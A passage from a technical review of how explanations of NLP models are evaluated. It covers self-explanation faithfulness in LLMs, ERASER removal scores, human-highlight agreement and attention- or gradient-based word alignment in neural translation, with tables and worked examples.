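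The two groups also measured different effects. If masking lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.99 to 0.60, the gap between two answers shrinks from 0.98 to 0.20. Brandl and Eberle's test counts this as a large effect, but Fayyaz and colleagues' test counts it as no effect because the label stays the same. Fayyaz and colleagues' test therefore favours methods that find enough words to change the label, while Brandl and Eberle's favours methods that find a few very influential words early, as the greedy search tries to do.

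The two groups also studied explanations for different sets of decisions. Brandl and Eberle asked the model to quote words only when its answer was correct, which excluded many of the climate claims. When the model is right, a quotation that gives a good reason for the correct label is more likely to match what the model used. Fayyaz and colleagues included wrong answers too, for which a sensible reason is more likely to be the wrong explanation.

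Together, the studies support treating the words a model quotes as candidates to test by removing them from the input, at least when a capable model does the task without special training. They don't show that a reader can rely on an untested quotation. *From Plausible to Actionable* even rejects existing faithfulness tests for self-explanations, arguing that their assumptions don't hold for large language models.

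### Larger and newer models

Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, found that explanations from models with 2 to 8 billion parameters can agree with human judgement without fully following the model's decision process. *Mind the Gap*, a 2025 follow-up, found the same on three tasks with models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. It also found that counterfactual explanations, which are supposed to change the model's prediction, don't always do so.

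*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) is more favourable to large models. Larger models made edits that changed their own decisions more often and that targeted more of the words people had highlighted. However, prompts that guided the models with rationales made the edits smaller and more like human ones but less faithful. Adjusting a prompt until the explanations look right may therefore make them less faithful.

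The largest test of current models, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), used explanations in prose and covered 18 models, including commercial ones such as Gemini 3. It tested whether an explanation helps an observer (another language model) predict what the explained model will do on related inputs. The explanations raised the observer's accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. With the best models, they corrected about a third of the observer's errors, which would raise an accuracy of 70%, for example, to about 80%.

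This is evidence that self-explanations contain information about a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the particular words a model quotes influenced its decision. An explanation could describe a model's general criteria well enough to predict its answers and still name the wrong words for one decision. Faithfulness rose with each increase in size among the six Qwen 3 models and tended to rise with size among the Gemma 3 models, but the commercial models showed no clear trend. More reasoning before the answer improved faithfulness only slightly.

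## How well removal tests and human highlights judge a rationale

Brandl and Eberle disagreed with Fayyaz and colleagues about quoted words partly because they measured the effect of removing words differently. Other researchers who study rationales must also choose how to measure this effect, and many use the scores from ERASER, the benchmark that introduced the current forms of sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

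### The datasets and scores of ERASER

DeYoung and colleagues put seven existing datasets into one format, with a label and human highlights for each text. The last column shows how much people agreed on which words to highlight, measured with Cohen's kappa.

| Dataset | Task | Average length (tokens) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Did a treatment raise, lower or not change an outcome? | 4,761 | – |
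| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question from a Wikipedia article | 3,583 | 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews | Is the review positive or negative? | 774 | 0.71 |
| FEVER | Do the sources support or refute a claim? | 327 | 0.85 |
| MultiRC | Is a proposed answer to a question correct? | 303 | 0.73 |
| CoS-E | Choose the answer to a common-sense question | 28 | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither? | 16 | 0.74 |

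Two of the agreement measures, the word-level (token) F1 and the phrase F1 that Brinner and Zarrieß also used, are for rationales that either include a word or leave it out. For phrase F1, two phrases match if they share more than half of the words they cover together. Suppose a person highlights "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" and a model selects the last four words. The phrases share four of the six words, so they match. If the model selects only "ruby red-amber", they share two of the six and don't match, although token F1 is still 0.5.

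The third measure, AUPRC, is for methods that give every word a score. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the cut-off drops from the highest score to the lowest. A perfect ranking has an AUPRC of 1, while a random ranking's AUPRC is roughly the share of words that people highlighted, so the same value can be good on one dataset and poor on another. On CoS-E, where people highlighted much of the text, random scores reached 0.594 and attention weights only 0.606.

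DeYoung and colleagues compute the removal scores by deleting or keeping the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and averaging the results. The table shows their results for three scoring methods on two datasets.

| Method | Movies: AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | e-SNLI: AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
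| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.416 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On the film reviews, attention matched human highlights best, while LIME did best on both removal scores. Combining these scores into one number would hide this difference, and DeYoung and colleagues deliberately don't favour any single score. On e-SNLI, keeping only the words with the most attention preserved the prediction less well than keeping random words.

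DeYoung and colleagues compared the rationales of select-then-predict models only with human highlights. They did not calculate removal scores for these models because they considered the rationales faithful by construction. On MultiRC, Lei and colleagues' 2016 model had a token F1 of 0.456 when trained with human highlights and 0 when trained on the labels alone. Its classification F1 was almost the same, at 0.655 and 0.648. Good predictions therefore don't show that a rationale is plausible. Select-then-predict models also need a test of faithfulness, because a selector and predictor can easily develop a code.

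### What a classifier does with a damaged text

A classifier trained on complete reviews has never learned how to handle a review with words removed. The model that confidently answered the one-word question "did" illustrates the danger. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, discuss a common form of this objection, that nobody can tell whether a drop in probability comes from the missing information or from the strangeness of the text. They find it too weak because, for a particular trained model, the change in words clearly caused the change in output.

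Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to show what a model learned from its data, but training data provide no guidance for texts unlike any in the data. The output for such texts therefore depends heavily on the random starting point and on technical settings. In their example, a BERT model learns to classify single words as positive or negative from a sentiment dictionary. To explain a prediction, a program replaces the word with BERT's mask symbol, which never appeared in the dictionary.

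Suppose two training runs produce models that both give "great" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one model happens to give the mask symbol 0.90 and the other 0.30. The comprehensiveness of "great" is then 0.05 in the first model and 0.65 in the second, even if the two models treat every real word identically.

Hase and colleagues address this by also training the classifier on damaged texts. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. Accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets, and the models handled removals much better. Hase and colleagues also compared five ways of removing a word: deleting it, setting its vector to zero, inserting a special symbol, averaging over possible substitutes, and blocking attention to it. Some of these produced less unusual inputs than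 others, but the choice of method helped far less than training on damaged texts.

This remedy has to come before the classifier goes into use. It can't correct the removal scores of a classifier already trained normally, because the retrained classifier may rely on different words.

### Raising the score without improving the explanation

A classifier's owner can also misuse training on damaged texts by choosing how the classifier responds to them. For example, a program could pass complete reviews to an ordinary classifier but return a probability of 0.5 whenever words are missing. Its predictions on complete reviews would be identical to the classifier's, but any rationale for a prediction of 0.90, even a single comma, would have a comprehensiveness of 0.40.

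The UNIREX experiments unintentionally produced a milder version of this effect, since even random words scored fairly well on comprehensiveness when the classifier was trained to fit them. A simple protection is to report the score of random words for the same classifier, as DeYoung and colleagues do. In the imaginary program, random words would also score 0.40, which would show that the rationale adds nothing.

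An explanation method can also optimize the score directly. Hase and colleagues gave several methods the same computing budget and compared them with a search that tries random subsets of words and keeps the best-scoring one. LIME, integrated gradients and other established methods did not consistently beat this random search. Only Parallel Local Search, which they designed to look for high-scoring subsets, did, improving on the second-best method by up to 5.4 points for sufficiency and 17 for comprehensiveness.

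Searching for the rationale with the highest removal score is useful if that score defines what the user wants to know. But the search will also find words that score well only because the classifier behaves oddly when they are removed, so a high score from this search is not independent evidence of faithfulness.

### Retraining after the removal

Another way to avoid strange inputs is to train a new model after removing the words. ROAR, which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, removes the supposedly most important part of every input, trains a new model on what remains, and measures how much accuracy falls. It repeats this with different amounts removed.

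ROAR measures how much information about the label remains in the altered texts, not what the original classifier used. Suppose the original classifier relies entirely on "delicious", but the colour words predict the label just as well. If an explanation correctly identifies "delicious" and ROAR removes it everywhere, the new model can learn from the colour words and be just as accurate. The explanation would then appear to have failed, even though it was correct.

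Hase and colleagues point out that ROAR also can't judge a single explanation, because it removes words from a whole dataset before retraining. The pattern of removals may also reveal the label. If a method removes five words from every positive review and three from every negative one, the new model may learn to predict the label from the number of gaps. EVAL-X, the evaluator that Jethani and colleagues trained on random subsets of the input, avoids this problem. But it is still a separate model, and Hase and colleagues object that its responses may not reflect how the original classifier works. Both procedures suit someone who wants to know which words are informative about the label in general.

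### What a good sufficiency score leaves open

Sufficiency is the difference between two probabilities, so a rationale can score well without strongly supporting the prediction. If a classifier gives the predicted class a probability of 0.60 on both the full text and the rationale, sufficiency is a perfect 0. If it gives 0.98 on the full text and 0.90 on the rationale, sufficiency is 0.08, which is slightly worse, although this rationale supports a much more confident prediction.

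Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested what sufficiency measures in practice. They calculated it for human highlights, always using the probability of the correct label. In one film-review sentence, the model assigned the positive label a higher probability from the highlighted words alone, "the greatest family-oriented", than from the full sentence, because the remaining words lowered that probability. They therefore propose calling the score "contextual impact".

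They used six datasets: argument detection, film reviews, hate speech, e-SNLI, and two datasets for grammar and name recognition that they converted into classification tasks. In these converted tasks, the model had to decide whether a sentence contained, for example, a person's name, and the name served as the highlight. Different versions of the datasets brought the total to 14 tasks. They trained four transformers with 110 to 160 million parameters three times each on every task.

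If a low sufficiency score meant that highlights were informative, models should learn more easily from highlights with low scores. Kamp and colleagues tested this in two ways. They trained models to identify the highlighted words, and they trained classifiers with a penalty when their attention differed from the highlights. The penalty helped in some cases, for example raising BERT's F1 on arguments about unfamiliar topics by 14% from a baseline of 0.692. But neither kind of learning was reliably related to sufficiency. The clearest relation across datasets was between sufficiency and the penalty's benefit for BERT, but the correlation of −0.49 was not significant with only six data points (p = 0.33).

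For individual texts, Kamp and colleagues often found the opposite of what they expected. The models were usually correct more often on the tenth of texts with the highest sufficiency scores than on the tenth with the lowest. On the tasks where learning from highlights had helped most, the difference was 62 percentage points for BERT and 75 for GPT-Neo, but only 9 for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT. They conclude that a high score shows how the context affects the prediction and gives little information about how strong the highlighted words are.

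Part of this pattern follows from the formula. In a two-class task, sufficiency can exceed 0.5 only if the model gives the correct label a probability above 0.5 on the full text, which means its prediction is correct. A score below −0.5 requires an incorrect prediction. Kamp and colleagues report these same thresholds for BERT on argument detection, so the thresholds are not independent evidence about the role of context. The lack of a reliable link between sufficiency and learning supports their conclusion better, though that result comes from small models with little tuning.

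On the hate-speech data, sufficiency was better for all four models when the rationale included every word that any annotator had marked than when it included only the words that all had marked. The disputed words may well contain useful evidence, as Kamp and colleagues suggest. But a longer rationale is also closer to the full text, so the model's probabilities for the two tend to be more similar whichever words are added.

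### When the criteria rank explanations in opposite orders

Even without strange inputs or manipulation, different criteria can favour different explanations. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third criterion, infidelity, which tests whether attribution scores correctly predict changes in the output. If the changes consist of deleting one word at a time, with $\phi_i$ for the score of word $i$, $d_i$ for the actual drop after deleting it and $l$ for the number of words, then

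$$\text{infidelity} = \frac{1}{l} \sum_i (\phi_i - d_i)^2$$

Low infidelity is good. Take an invented classifier that gives a beer's look a good rating with these probabilities:

| Words in the text | Probability |
|---|---|
| superb, lovely, colour | 0.95 |
| lovely, colour | 0.90 |
| superb, colour | 0.90 |
| superb, lovely | 0.80 |
| superb | 0.80 |
| colour | 0.40 |

Deleting "superb" or "lovely" lowers the probability by 0.05, and deleting "colour" lowers it by 0.15. We compare three explanations, taking the highest-scoring word of each as its rationale.

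| Explanation | superb | lovely | colour | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.0075 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.0675 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

Any two of the three criteria rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency ranks A above B, because "superb" alone keeps the probability high, while infidelity and comprehensiveness rank B above A. Infidelity ranks A above C, but comprehensiveness does the reverse. B and C get the same two removal scores because they have the same top word, even though C greatly exaggerates the effect of "colour". In Shanklin and colleagues' four-feature example, each criterion ranks a different explanation first.

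They trace such disagreements to three choices. A criterion has to fix which altered inputs it compares with the original, how it assesses the model's response to each, and how it combines the assessments. They describe eight criteria in this form, including these five:

| Criterion | Comparison | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Altered copies from a chosen distribution | Squared error of the predicted change | Mean |
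| Faithfulness correlation | Copies without random sets of features | Actual drop and the sum of the removed features' scores | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The text without the rationale | Drop, where large is good | Mean of one value |
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | Drop, where small is good | Mean of one value |
| AOPC | Copies without the top-ranked features, at several cut-offs | Drop, where large is good | Mean |

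Shanklin and colleagues argue that these criteria measure different things, rather than the same thing more or less well. A highlight alone doesn't specify whether the words are enough to support the prediction or whether the prediction depends on them. Sufficiency tests the first claim and comprehensiveness tests the second, and a rationale may pass one test and fail the other. Their description covers only tests of a fixed model, so it leaves out ROAR. It also doesn't solve the problem of strange inputs, because every comparison still needs an altered text.

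They use notices to people refused credit to show how a setting can guide the choice. American law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal. One method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed compares the applicant with an approved profile. It divides the difference in score among the applicant's characteristics by averaging each one's effect over all the orders in which they could be replaced, much as Shapley value sampling does.

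Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method gives credit history and credit use 2 points each, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. An applicant whose credit use was recorded wrongly would have no reason to check it.

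This suggests testing each characteristic separately, but that can fail too. If the penalty applied when either characteristic was bad, correcting only one would change nothing, and neither would appear important. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave open how to treat combined effects, but they find good reasons to compare the applicant with someone who barely qualified, because the notice should show where the application fell short.

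### How people choose their highlights

People's highlights depend on their instructions. *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification*, a survey by Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), found that very few studies explicitly ask annotators for all the relevant words. Most ask for something like the most useful sentences, or enough words to support the label. If a model then finds all the evidence, many of the words in its rationale will count as wrong because the annotators stopped early. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend relying on recall in this case, and on precision when people marked everything but the model selects only a few words.

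DeYoung and colleagues had the same problem. Most of the original highlights were sufficient but incomplete, so they collected more complete ones for all the film reviews in the test set and for part of the BoolQ and Evidence Inference data. On e-SNLI, the instructions could even rule out a correct rationale. For neutral pairs, annotators could highlight words only in the second sentence, so a model that relied on a word in the first sentence would get no credit for including it in its rationale.

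According to *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022), the CoS-E annotators had to highlight words that justified the correct answer, but didn't have to show how they would have found it. Their highlights may therefore differ from the words that led a person to the answer, let alone those that led a model to it.

The kappas in ERASER, which DeYoung and colleagues call substantial or better, may overstate human agreement. On BoolQ, the film reviews and e-SNLI, they compared individual annotators with a majority that presumably included the individual's own marks. If three people each marked half of the words at random, each would agree with the majority on 75% of the words, giving a kappa of 0.5 instead of 0. Herrewijnen and colleagues report that agreement is often low across the literature, though usually better than chance.

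Some differences between annotators are systematic. The survey describes a legal dataset where one group of annotators reasoned holistically and another marked the bare minimum, and a study that found consistent differences between demographic groups. Averaging annotators' highlights can therefore produce a result that doesn't represent anyone's reasons very well.

Human highlights are a worse test of faithfulness, because the annotators never saw how the model made its prediction. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which human highlights scored poorly on removal tests. If a rationale disagrees with the highlights, the comparison alone doesn't show whether the model used a bad reason or the explanation method misrepresented a good one.

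Agreement with human highlights is the right measure when the rationale has to help people with the task. A doctor looking for the sentences in a trial report that support a conclusion needs good evidence, whether or not the program used the same sentences. Comparing a rationale with human highlights also helps to find shortcuts, once other tests have supported the rationale's faithfulness. If a faithful rationale highlights only the name of a film, that is a good reason to inspect the training data.

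### Recovering the prediction from the explanation

Another kind of test treats an explanation as a message. Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, have an explainer send a few words from the text to a "layperson", who never sees the rest and has to guess the classifier's prediction. With $C(x_n)$ for the prediction on text $n$ and $L(m_n)$ for the layperson's guess from message $m_n$, the communication success rate is

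$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} [C(x_n) = L(m_n)]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. The guess has to match the prediction, even if the prediction is wrong. In most of their experiments, the layperson was a simple linear classifier that ignored word order. Treviso and Martins kept it simple because a powerful one might guess correctly even from a poor explanation.

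The table gives the success rate (in percent) for messages of 5 words on SST, 10 on IMDB and Yelp, and 4 on SNLI. On SNLI, the message comes from the first sentence, and the layperson also sees the full second sentence. "Erasure" repeatedly removes the word with the most attention and reruns the classifier.

| Explainer | SST | IMDB | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 69.4 | 67.3 | 58.3 | 75.8 |
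| Gradient times input | 79.4 | 86.3 | 70.5 | 76.7 |
| Erasure | 80.1 | 92.2 | 78.7 | 77.9 |
| Attention | 84.2 | 93.1 | 81.0 | 78.7 |

Attention did best here, but in ERASER it had lower comprehensiveness than gradients and LIME on the film reviews and e-SNLI. Both results can be true because words can be good clues to a prediction without having caused it. The differences on SNLI mean little, since the layperson guessed correctly about 74% of the time from the second sentence alone.

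Longer messages helped only up to a point. If the message is the whole text, the layperson becomes an ordinary classifier, with no information about what the other classifier decided. In removal tests, by contrast, keeping the full text gives perfect sufficiency.

Treviso and Martins also trained an explainer and a layperson together. Such a pair could easily develop a code, so the researchers banned very common words such as "the" from the messages and hid the classifier's prediction from the explainer most of the time. For 200 texts from each of two datasets, they then showed two people the message's words in shuffled order.

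| Explainer | IMDB: people | IMDB: machine | SNLI: people | SNLI: machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 73.5 | 84.5 | 65.8 | 72.5 |
| Attention | 89.3 | 93.0 | 72.0 | 76.5 |
| Trained together with the layperson | 96.8 | 98.5 | 58.0 | 93.5 |

On the film reviews, people guessed nearly all the classifier's predictions from fewer than three words on average. On SNLI, the machine layperson did very well with the jointly trained explainer's messages, but people did worse with them than with any other explainer's. This is probably because the words had become a code that only the machine could decode, despite precautions against this. A machine's success with an explanation is therefore weak evidence that the explanation will help people.

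People can also guess a classifier's prediction correctly from an explanation that isn't faithful. An explainer that knows the prediction can send "wonderful" whenever the classifier predicts a positive review and the word is in the text. People would guess correctly even if the classifier had relied on the name of the director. Treviso and Martins therefore treat communication success as a criterion of plausibility. To encourage faithfulness, they also trained the joint explainer to predict the classifier's internal vectors, but a high success rate doesn't show that this made the explanations faithful.

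## Attention weights and gradients as word alignments in translation models

Researchers also compare explanations of translation models with human annotations, but the annotators link words between a sentence and its translation instead of highlighting words in one text. The alignment error rate measures how much a method's links differ from the annotators' links. Like agreement with human highlights, it measures plausibility, yet many studies use it to decide which explanation method is best.

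The tutorial *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) explains that a neural translation model can learn to translate without any links between source and target words. People still want these links to analyse translation errors, help human translators, and copy annotations from one language to another. Attention weights seem to provide them without extra computation.

### Turning weights into links

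The usual procedure links each output word to the source word with the largest attention weight. A transformer computes several sets of weights in every layer, and each set comes from a part called a head. The procedure therefore averages the weights over the $H$ heads of a layer first. With $\alpha_{ij}^h$ for the weight that head $h$ gives to source word $j$ at output word $i$, the linked source word is

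$$\arg\max_j \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha_{ij}^h$$

Suppose a model is translating "the man" and is about to produce "homme", and one of its layers has two attention heads. One head gives "man" a weight of 0.7 and "the" 0.3, and the other gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The averages are 0.45 for "man" and 0.55 for "the", so the procedure aligns "homme" with "the", even though the first head gave "man", the correct word, the larger weight.

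Annotators often disagree about links, so the alignment error rate, which goes back to Och and Ney, uses two reference sets. $S$ contains the sure links, and $P$ contains these and all the links that are merely possible. With $A$ for the computed links, the error rate is

$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

For the French sentence "Le programme a été mis en application" and its English translation, "And the program has been implemented", annotators might mark the links for "Le", "programme", "a" and "été" as sure, and the three links from "implemented" to "mis", "en" and "application" as possible. $S$ then has four links and $P$ has all seven. A model links "Le", "programme" and "a" correctly, but links "été", "mis" and "en" to "implemented" and "application" to "program". Three of its seven links are in $S$ and five are in $P$, so the error rate is $1 - (3 + 5)/(7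 + 4) \approx 0.27$. The error rate would be 0 if the model found all seven reference links, or only the four sure ones.

Human reference alignments usually belong to an existing translation. To use them, researchers make the model process that translation word by word, even where it would have generated different words. This procedure, called forced decoding, can produce an explanation for a word to which the model assigned a low probability.

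### Where attention and alignment diverge

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared the attention weights of recurrent models with word links from fast-align, a statistical program descended from the IBM models of Brown and colleagues. In five of six translation directions, fast-align linked 72.5% to 78.0% of the output words to the source word with the most attention. From German to English, the figure was only 14.9%. In a German example, all the links seemed to be off by one position, although the translations were high quality. Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation for this.

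They pointed out that attention has a broader role than alignment. To translate a verb, a model may also need to attend to its subject and object. Because the encoder mixes information across words, a model could also get the word it needs by attending to a neighbouring position. This might explain the shifted links, but their comparison doesn't test it.

Evidence about recurrent models is mixed. Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, report that Ghader and Monz earlier found attention in a recurrent model to have an error rate close to that of the statistical aligner GIZA++. Ding and colleagues found a much larger difference from German to English, with error rates of 42.8% for attention and 21.0% for GIZA++. They suspect that this is largely because their model splits rare words into pieces.

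Transformers add the problem of choosing a layer. *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment* (Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero, 2019) notes that models with many layers and heads translate better but make it harder to determine which source words matter. *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports the error rate for each layer of a six-layer transformer.

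| AER (%) by layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 73.3 | 52.7 | 45.2 | 51.2 | 86.9 | 92.1 |
| German to English | 88.4 | 72.1 | 56.7 | 54.0 | 82.4 | 94.0 |

A comparison method linked words that occur together in translated sentence pairs more often than chance would predict. It needs no translation model, and its error rates were 65.7% for Chinese and 53.0% for German. Even the transformer's best layer did slightly worse on German.

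Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found a reason for at least some of the errors in the early layers. When a decoder has just received the word "a" and is about to produce "student", its later layers attend to the German "Schüler" ("student"), but its earlier layers still attend to "ein" ("a"). Reading the early weights as an explanation of the next output word therefore aligns every source word one step late, matching "ein" with "student" instead of "a".

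Kobayashi and colleagues corrected this by assigning the weights to the word that the decoder had just received. For German-to-English translation, the best layer's error rate was 29.8% with this correction and 47.7% without it. The best layer was layer 2 for the input word and layer 4 or 5 for the output word, depending on the training run.

### Links from gradients

Ding and colleagues raise a more basic objection to using attention weights as links. A model computes the weights before it chooses the output word, so they can't depend on that choice. For example, the German sentence "Heute komme ich" could become "Today I'm coming" or "I'm coming today". If the first English word is "Today", it should be linked to "Heute", and if it is "I'm", it should be linked to "ich", but the attention weights are the same in both cases.

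A gradient can depend on which output word is chosen, because it starts from that word's probability. Ding and colleagues score source words with gradient times input, as others do for classifiers. The sign of the score matters for alignment, because people link a word only to source words that support it. In one German sentence, "nur" ("only") had a strong influence on the English word "should", so a score that ignores the sign would suggest a link. The signed score was strongly negative, which means that "nur" made "should" less likely.

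In a transformer, gradients can also change sharply with small changes in the input. Ding and colleagues therefore used SmoothGrad, which averages the scores over many copies of the input (30 in this study), each with random noise added to the word vectors. They also averaged attention weights over noisy copies to check whether averaging alone caused any improvement.

| AER (%), German to English | Convolutional model | Recurrent model | Transformer |
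|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 38.5 | 42.8 | 53.4 |
| Attention, averaged over noisy copies | 40.2 | 47.3 | 55.8 |
| Gradient times input | 33.1 | 47.5 | 77.7 |
| Gradient times input with SmoothGrad | 27.3 | 31.4 | 36.4 |

The convolutional model, which reads a sentence through windows of neighbouring words, had the lowest error rate with SmoothGrad, slightly below fast-align's 28.4%. On the transformer, the plain gradient was much worse than attention, and SmoothGrad more than halved the gradient's error rate. Averaging didn't help attention here, so noise alone doesn't explain the improvement. Ding and colleagues chose the amount of noise and the number of copies using 30 of the 508 test sentences, which gives the transformer's result a slight advantage.

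Another test used the models' own translations. SmoothGrad's error rate for the transformer fell to 26.6%, partly because the models' translations are more literal and so easier to align. However, the reference links came from automatic aligners, so this test measures agreement with those aligners.

### Links from removing a source word

Li and colleagues apply the deletion score for classifiers to translation and call it prediction difference. It is the drop in an output word's probability when the vector of one source word is set to zero. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and the output word is aligned with the source word that has the highest score. For example, if the probability of "program" falls from 0.9 to 0.2 without "programme" and to 0.8 without "Le", the score is 0.7 for "programme" and 0.1 for "Le".

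Li and colleagues also tried replacing the source word with random words. The error rate from Chinese to English was 44.9% with one random replacement and 41.7% with 50. A single zero vector gave 41.8%, almost as good as 50 random words, with less computation. They suggest that the zero vector works because dropout, which was used in training, also sets parts of the network's input to zero at random, so the model has been trained to handle such gaps.

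Even the method that needs less computation takes time. *Leveraging Neural Machine Translation for Word Alignment* (2021) reports an average of 1.5 seconds per sentence pair on an ordinary processor for a method of this kind.

Li and colleagues compared prediction difference with a small alignment model that they trained on the transformer's internal vectors, using links from fast-align as the correct answers. They tested both methods on existing translations and then on the transformer's own translations of 200 Chinese sentences, for which people drew new links.

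| AER (%) | Chinese to English | German to English | Own translations from Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, best layer | 45.2 | 54.0 | – |
| Prediction difference | 41.8 | 42.8 | 20.4 |
| Trained alignment model | 38.9 | 39.3 | 29.8 |
| fast-align | 36.6 | 26.6 | 25.2 |

Prediction difference did worst of the three on existing translations but best on the transformer's own. The rates in the last column aren't directly comparable with the others, because the translations and reference links are different. But the change in ranking suggests that forced decoding can favour a method that captures a lot of information about the two languages over one that follows the model's predictions.

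### Multiplying weights by vector length

Attention can also produce better links without gradients or removal. A head first transforms each source vector $x_j$ into a new vector $f(x_j)$, then multiplies it by the attention weight and adds up the results:

$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$$

A large weight on a very short vector contributes almost nothing to this sum. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore measure the length, or norm, of each weighted vector, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$, instead of the weight alone. With invented numbers for a decoder about to produce "student":

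| Source token | Weight | Length of $f(x_j)$ | Length of weighted vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ein | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Schüler | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| end-of-sentence symbol | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The weights link "student" to the end-of-sentence symbol, but the norms link it to "Schüler". For a whole layer, the calculation adds the weighted vectors of all heads before measuring the length of the sum, so contributions in opposite directions can cancel out.

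Kobayashi and colleagues trained five transformers from different random starting points and averaged their alignment error rates. Using vector norms instead of attention weights lowered the best layer's error rate from 47.7% to 41.4% for alignments with the word the decoder was producing, and from 29.8% to 25.0% for alignments with the word it had just received. On the same German and English data, the 25.0% rate is better than fast-align's 28.4% but worse than GIZA++'s 21.0%.

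They also used the layer with the largest average norm, which can be identified without human links. Its error rate was 25.0% when its vectors were assigned to the word just received, but 83.0% when the same vectors were assigned to the word being produced. The layer that adds the most source information therefore gives a very good alignment, but for the previous word.

### Why a lower error rate does not show faithfulness

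GIZA++ had the lowest error rate on the German and English data, but it does not use the translation model. Its links therefore give a good account of which words correspond in two sentences, but they are not evidence of what the model used.

A faithful explanation can also have a high error rate. In the earlier example from Bahdanau and colleagues, a model needs the noun "man" to choose the French article "l'", so a link from "l'" to "man" describes a real dependence. If the reference alignment links "l'" only to "the", the link to "man" counts as an error. Ding and colleagues advise against using word alignment as a benchmark for gradient methods because the alignments are ambiguous. They suggest simpler tasks with clear answers, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject.

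Correcting for the one-step shift lowers the error rate but doesn't explain the prediction better. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, point out that links for the word just received show how similar the decoder's representation of that word is to the source vectors, and reveal less about which source words led to the next output word. For example, an accurate link between "a" and "ein" doesn't explain why the decoder produced "student" after receiving "a".

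Training a model to produce links has a similar drawback. The alignment model of Li and colleagues learned from fast-align, so its links partly reflect how fast-align aligns words. Zenkel and colleagues add a part to the transformer that must predict the next word from the encoder's information alone, and they adjust its attention to favour a given output word. Ding and colleagues report an error rate of 26.6% for this method, but the links describe the added part rather than the original decoder, which also uses the target prefix.

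### What attention to the end of the sentence does

Ferrando and Costa-jussà examined alignment errors in attention weights and found that a large share of output words attend mainly to the end-of-sentence symbol or the final full stop of the source. In the best layer for aligning the word being produced, 60.6% of the errors occur when a function or content word, a word without a direct translation, or the last piece of a split word attends to one of these tokens.

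These links look absurd as translations, but they make sense once the vector lengths are known. In five training runs, the model always chose one of the two tokens and made its transformed vector almost zero. Attending to this token therefore adds hardly anything from the source. The decoder adds the result of attention to the vector it already has, which contains information from the target prefix:

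$$\text{new vector} = \text{attention result} + \text{previous vector}$$

When the attention output is close to zero, the model's prediction depends mostly on the target prefix. More weight on the end-of-sentence symbol reduces the influence of the source sentence.

To check this, Ferrando and Costa-jussà measured the contributions of the source and the prefix directly. They added a little noise to the source vectors, left the prefix unchanged, and computed the variance of the output word's probability over $N$ noisy copies:

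$$C_S(y_i) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left(p_n - \bar{p}\right)^2$$

Here $p_n$ is the probability with noisy copy $n$, and $\bar{p}$ is the average. Adding noise to the prefix instead gives $C_T$. If noise in the source produces probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and noise in the prefix produces 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81, then $C_S$ is about 0.0067 and $C_T$ is a hundred times smaller, so this word depends mostly on the source, at least for small changes.

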